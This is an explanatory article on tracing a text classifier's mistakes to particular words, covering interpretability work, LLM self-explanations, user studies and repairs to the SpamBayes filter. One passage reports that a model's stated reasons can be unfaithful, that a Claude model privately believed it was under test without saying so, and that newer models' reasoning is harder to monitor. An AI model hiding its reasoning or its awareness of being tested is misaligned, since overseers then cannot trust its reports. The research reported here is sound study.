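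Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on understanding networks completely by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

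In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the research company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, without training a second set of units. In one image model, ordinary improvements to the design made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis. If it is correct, tracing a mistake through a network will become much easier, but the result will still be a diagram of neurons that respond to combinations of words.

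### Asking the model for its reasons

An LLM can also explain its label in ordinary language. If someone asks why it marked the dentist's message as spam, it might reply that "free" and "click" are typical of advertising. The reply is plausible, but a person who had never seen the model's computation could have written it. The model generates its explanation token by token, like any other text, and this process doesn't ensure that the explanation matches how the model chose the label.

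A model's reasons for a label can influence the label only if the model writes them first, because they then become part of the text it reads when it chooses the label. Even then, the model may have settled on the label before writing the reasons. Reasons that it writes after the label may still describe the cause correctly.

Researchers using circuit tracing found a related pattern in poetry. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku began the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words, such as "rabbit", were already active. Suppressing them changed the ending. The researchers found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. A reader of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's blog post about the research, commented that one of its mathematical examples has the same structure. Claude chose the final number first and then worked out steps that led to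 it, so the written steps did not produce the answer.

A model's output can also leave something out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of an LLM to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers had to confirm these cases with other methods because the training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward true ones.

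These experiments show that stated reasons can be wrong or incomplete, but they don't measure how often this happens when a model classifies a message. The problem may be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

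One can at least check a classifier's stated reason. If the model gives "free" as the reason for its label, one can delete the word and request the label again, without including the earlier answer in the input. If the label stays the same, "free" wasn't necessary, though it may still have been one of several sufficient reasons, as with the stricter mail filter. If the label changes, "free" mattered, but other words the model didn't name may have mattered too.

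### Sums over something other than words

A designer can combine a neural network with an additive model. The network might read a film review and rate from 0 to 1 how strongly it makes certain points, after which a logistic regression adds up the ratings:

| Term | Rating | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| base term | | | −0.50 |
| praises the acting | 0.9 | +1.5 | +1.35 |
| complains about the plot | 0.8 | −2.0 | −1.60 |
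| **score** | | | **−0.75** |

The table is exact, and its rows may be more useful than a list of words. It also works for "the acting was not good" if the network rates that sentence correctly. But if the review doesn't complain about the plot, the rating of 0.8 is the mistake, and tracing that rating to particular words is the original problem again.

Another option is to divide the score among groups of words. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes networks that learn which features to group together. It also proves that attributions to single features fail even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while attributions to groups can succeed. If "not good" is a group, the phrase gets the whole −2, which doesn't have to be split between the two words. A reader would still want to know why the network chose that group.

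The network by Card, Zhang and Smith adds up training examples instead. All these designs keep the exact sum by allowing rows that are not plain words.

### Which impossibility survives

People can trace at least some of a neural network's mistakes to particular words, even though it is sometimes called a black box. The owner of a network can record every calculation it performs, and anyone who can run it can delete a word and see whether the label changes. The definition of a minimal removal set doesn't require an additive score, so it applies to an LLM as well as to the dentist's filter. The search takes longer for an LLM and may not find the smallest set, but deleting the words in any set it finds does change that classifier's label.

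Shapley values and integrated gradients for a neural network do add up to its score, if one computes them precisely. Once one decides what replaces a missing word, Shapley values are also the only division of the score that satisfies a certain short list of fairness conditions. But the scores don't determine whether to accept those conditions, and someone who wants to know what happens without "good" has no reason to accept them.

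The difficulty also affects classifiers other than neural networks. In Graham's filter, a token's effect depends on which other tokens are among the 15 strongest. But a neural network may be nearly additive for a particular message. Suppose that deleting "free" lowers a network's score by 1.6, deleting "click" lowers it by 1.2, and deleting both lowers it by 2.9. The interaction between the two words is then only 0.1, so treating their contributions as separate would be a good approximation. Checking one pair takes four runs of the network.

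If "good" raises the score on its own but lowers it after "not", no single number for "good" can be right in both texts. A classifier with such interactions has no list of fixed word contributions that gives the correct score for every version of a message, and more computing power or better access to the network won't produce one.

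## What people do with a traced error

A word-list classifier provides an exact list of each word's contribution to a decision, which a large neural network lacks. But people who inspect the list may not understand it, and after finding the word behind a mistake, they still have to decide what to do about it.

### Reading a list of 35,000 weights

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several senses in which a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can consider all of it at once and work through every step of its calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning.

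A linear model with a large vocabulary has too many weights for anyone to keep in mind. Reading 35,000 weights at one per second would take almost ten hours. Lipton therefore denies that linear models are inherently interpretable and suggests that a very large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A person can check a single decision by hand even if they can't grasp the classifier as a whole. Lipton notes that a decision tree can be enormous even though each decision follows only one short path through it. With a word list, a message with 100 different words similarly needs at most 100 look-ups and additions, however long the list is.

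Decomposability is less affected, because each weight still belongs to a recognisable word, but the meaning of the weight is less clear. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. In an example from Qu, Arguello and Wang, the word "problems" counts as evidence of a favourable product review. Perhaps satisfied customers often write "no problems", but the weight alone doesn't show that.

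Jalali, Zhou and Yu (2023) found in *Multi-resolution Interpretation and Diagnostics Tool for Natural Language Classifiers* that reading only the most important words is of limited use to a reviewer. With tens of thousands of words in the vocabulary, even the top ones contribute little to overall performance and occur in few messages, so a reviewer may need to go through at least 100. They tested a neural network, but the difficulty comes from the size of the vocabulary. Martens and Provost needed more than 2,000 words to cover half of their pages.

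### Letting users change the weights

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) tested whether ordinary users could correct a classifier if they saw the words it used. Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience each had 30 minutes to improve a naive Bayes classifier that sorted messages into hockey and baseball. The classifier started with ten labelled messages and a list of ten words. Another 1,185 messages had no labels.

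The 37 people in the control group could only label messages. The other 40 could also see how each word had affected a prediction, add or remove words, and drag a bar up or down to change a word's importance. Dragging the bar changed the number, normally one, that naive Bayes adds to the word's count. Before a user added a word, the program showed how many messages contained it.

The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score. It combines the share of messages given a label that were labeled correctly with the share of messages needing that label that received it. A perfect score is 1.

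| | Could see and change words | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled, average | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with the short word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

With the short list, the group that could change words did better. On average, they added 34.5 words and removed 7.4 of the original ten. The third row comes from a later calculation that used only people's labels and ignored their changes to the words. There, the control group, which had labelled almost four times as many messages, came out ahead. So half an hour of plain labelling produced the best classifier, provided the classifier could use every word. Changing words was more valuable per action than labelling, which matters when there are few messages to label or little time.

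To measure understanding, the researchers asked participants why a similar classifier would give each of 12 short messages its label. The groups differed mainly on words with no obvious connection to the topic, where they averaged 6.8 and 2.8 out of 8. But the group that had seen the words also had a chart of the new classifier's words during this test, so their scores partly reflect how well they could read it. Few people in either group understood that the number of messages in each folder, which sets the base term, also affected the result.

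Telling hockey from baseball may be an easy case, because most people can think of words that distinguish them. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer studied people who chose words for a sentiment classifier. On average, their changes did not improve the classifier and risked fitting it too closely to the examples at hand.

### Predicting a classifier and catching its mistakes

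If people understand a classifier, they should be able to predict what it will do. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, asked people to guess whether a classifier would call a hotel review genuine or fake. The participants then edited the review to lower the classifier's confidence, without changing the experience that the review described. One of the classifiers was a logistic regression on single words. During practice, one group saw its weights as highlighting on the review and another group did not. Neither group saw any highlighting in the test:

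| | With weights in practice | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Fall in confidence, practice | 21.3 points | 8.0 points |
| Fall in confidence, test | 8.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Labels changed, practice | 36.7% | 8.2% |
| Labels changed, test | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Both groups' guesses were barely better than chance, even though the classifier was as simple as text classifiers get. The weights were very useful for editing while people could see them, but little of that advantage remained once the weights were hidden. The evidence for the three-point difference in the test is weak. The practice results are more relevant to someone tracing a mistake, who can keep the weights on the screen.

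Arora and colleagues also tried a neural network, BERT. They trained a linear model to imitate it and showed participants the linear model's 20 strongest words for each label, along with highlighting based on its weights. In the later test, these participants changed 31.6% of BERT's labels, compared with 12.4% for people who had seen no explanation and 7.7% for people who had seen LIME's highlighting. This suggests that an approximate word list can teach people something about a network even when no exact list exists.

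Seeing how a model works can even make its mistakes harder to catch. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated apartment prices rather than classifying text, with help from a linear model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its estimates.

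People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting its estimates, but they didn't follow its good estimates any more closely. The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this estimate less than those who couldn't, although the cause was on their screen. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

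The likely reason is information overload. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartment, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they first wrote down their own estimates. If this carries over to text, someone checking a spam filter should read the message and decide whether it is spam before looking at the table of contributions.

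More recent studies of text have not settled whether highlighted words help people catch errors. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses earlier experiments by estimating how much an explanation could improve people's decisions in principle. Highlighting could substantially help people spot fake reviews, which they do badly unaided. Most explanations offered almost nothing that people couldn't work out themselves when judging whether a review was favourable.

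Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to rate two kinds of explanation for a fake-review detector. One kind highlighted words, and the other was an LLM's plain-language account, built around things people look for in a review, such as coherence and detail about the experience. People rated the plain-language accounts higher for understandability, satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness. These ratings don't show whether people noticed more of the detector's mistakes, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong label could make the mistake harder to notice.

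### Working out what a repair will do

People don't have to predict the effects of a repair by intuition, because arithmetic can do it for them. If someone changes a word's weight, the score of every message that contains the word changes by a known amount:

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + (\text{new weight} - \text{old weight}) \times \text{count}$$

Deleting "free" from the dentist's filter changes the word's weight from 1.6 to 0. A message that contains the word once loses 1.6 points, so it moves from the spam folder to the inbox only if its old score was above 0 and no higher than 1.6. Before changing the filter, anyone with a collection of scored messages can list the ones that will move.

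Suppose the filter's owner has a labelled collection in which 1,785 messages contain "free" once each:

| Old score | Legitimate | Spam | After deleting "free" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | 260 | 45 | stay in the inbox |
| above 0, up to 1.6 | 30 | 120 | move to the inbox |
| above 1.6 | 10 | 1,320 | stay in the spam folder |

Deleting the word lets through 30 more legitimate messages, including the dentist's, but also 120 more spams, so the filter makes 90 more mistakes than before. That may still be an improvement, since missing a dentist's reminder is worse than deleting an advertisement by hand. The change is worthwhile if losing one legitimate message is worse than receiving four spams.

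A smaller change may be better. Suppose that 20 of the 30 legitimate messages and 45 of the 120 spams scored no more than 1.0. Lowering the weight to 0.6 instead of 0 would let only those through, including the dentist's message, whose score would fall from 0.8 to −0.2. Deleting the word would let through another 10 legitimate messages but also another 75 spams, or 7.5 spams for each legitimate message. Someone who considers a lost message five times as bad as a spam should therefore lower the weight, while someone who agrees with Graham that it is about ten times as bad should delete the word.

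The list of messages is exact only for the stored mail. For future mail it is an estimate based on a small sample of 30 messages. Messages not used in training are better for this, because a classifier usually fits its training messages too well. If a filter rescales its counts or uses only the 15 strongest tokens, the owner has to rerun it on the whole collection instead of subtracting 1.6 from each score.

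Retraining after the deletion also makes the list unreliable, since the weights of other words may change to compensate. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes a logistic regression that searched records of AI agents' work for the step marked as the error, relying on words such as "already", "keeps" and "repetitive loop". The researchers deleted recurring phrases from the text and retrained the classifier, but it still found the marked step in 306 of 311 records. Deleting a word from the training text may therefore do little to stop a classifier from using the pattern behind it.

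### The same error rate with different errors

The developers of SpamBayes learned early that a repair can replace one group of mistakes with another. Peters at first kept "FREE" and "free" as separate tokens, but on 1 September 2002 he tested ignoring capitalization. While the tests were still running, he noted in SpamBayes' *Pre-Sourceforge ChangeLog* (2002) that the change looked like a bad idea for the false positive rate. Less than three hours later, he recorded that it was "here to stay".

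The final results showed no effect on the false positive rate and a slight but significant fall in false negatives, but the false positives were different messages. The filter no longer flagged conference announcements that told readers in capital letters to visit a website. It now flagged some off-topic messages about money, because it no longer distinguished "money" from "MONEY".

Anyone who had traced one of the conference announcements would have thought the repair a success, but it made the result worse for a message about money. The error rate showed neither effect. It was also too coarse to show small improvements. Each test used 4,000 legitimate messages, so one message changed the rate by 0.025 percentage points, and Peters wrote that he could no longer really measure progress on false positives.

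Two days later, Peters changed how the program handled HTML code in plain-text messages. This ended the false positives caused by people writing about HTML, but it created a small new class of them because the program sometimes cut out text that wasn't HTML. In one message, the remaining pieces looked like a spam phrase. The number of different false positives across the tests rose from 8 to 9, while false negatives fell from 292 to 284.

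The project came to rely on such tests more than on anyone's reasoning about words. In *full o' spaces*, a discussion on the project's mailing list, the developer Anthony Baxter insisted that no change should go into the program unless tests had shown that it improved results. According to *Tokens*, another message on the list, the program ended up preserving capitals in subject lines and ignoring them almost everywhere else, justified only by the old test results. *Mixed case words in heading* (Peters, 2003) describes the overall error rates with and without capitals as indistinguishable, although Baxter recalled that preserving capitals had worked noticeably worse with small training collections.

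### Choosing a repair

A single traced error doesn't show how many others have the same cause. Jalali and colleagues recommend sorting mistakes into groups first, for example by how many unknown words each text contains. In an example they made up, a classifier misses a complaint in Spanish because the word "decepcionante" (disappointing) isn't in its vocabulary. Adding that word would do little to help it classify other Spanish complaints, so it needs to be trained on Spanish texts.

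Deleting a word from the list makes sense when the texts rarely use it with the meaning it was listed for, which is why Loughran and McDonald left "tax" off their replacement list for finance. Deleting "free" is harder to justify because most of the messages that contain it in the invented collection are spam, so the deletion would remove useful evidence along with the mistakes. The decision then depends on how many messages would change class and how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

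The narrowest repair is an exception, such as accepting all mail from the dentist's address. It lets spam through only if a spammer forges that address, but it doesn't help other people who write that they are free on Tuesday. Exceptions work best when one identifiable source causes many errors, like the computer that kept sending reboot requests on September 11. They can also cover a type of text. After SpamBayes flagged a message that quoted a long scam letter, Warsaw (2002), in *test sets?*, suggested treating words in quoted lines differently.

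If a word has a harmless meaning in a recognisable context, adding a phrase is more precise than deleting the word. Giving "free on Tuesday" a weight of −1.6 would cancel the effect of "free" wherever that phrase occurs, without affecting other messages. The shorter phrase "free on" would cover more appointments, but it would also match "free on all orders over $50". As with a single word, the owner can search the stored mail for the phrase before adding it.

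When training messages are mislabeled, the right repair is to correct the labels and retrain. Peters's classifier kept flagging some of the messages he had been using as examples of legitimate mail, and he found that they were obvious spam. He replaced them with other messages, and the reported false positive rate fell to about 0.2%. Some of the apparent errors had been correct decisions, so changing word weights to prevent them would have made the filter worse.

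Retraining can also help when the labels are right but the training collection has no similar message. *A spectacular false positive* (Peters, 2003) describes a colleague's statistical report, with almost no English text, that SpamBayes gave the highest possible spam score. Peters added the report to the training collection as legitimate mail, and the next one like it received the lowest possible spam score. Changing weights by hand would have been hopeless, since the report had hardly any ordinary words whose weights could be adjusted. But retraining can affect many words at once, so the owner has to run the new classifier on the stored mail to see what else has changed.

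Some errors aren't worth repairing. Warsaw wondered whether the quoted scam letter was one of them. A message that quotes a scam at length contains nearly all of the scam's words, so changing their weights enough to let it through would probably let real scams through too. Graham regarded false positives as bugs, but Peters argued that no method could eliminate them, not even having people read the mail. Accepting an error is reasonable if it is rare and every available repair would do more harm. It is much less reasonable if the sender has no other way to reach the recipient, or if the same people's messages keep disappearing.
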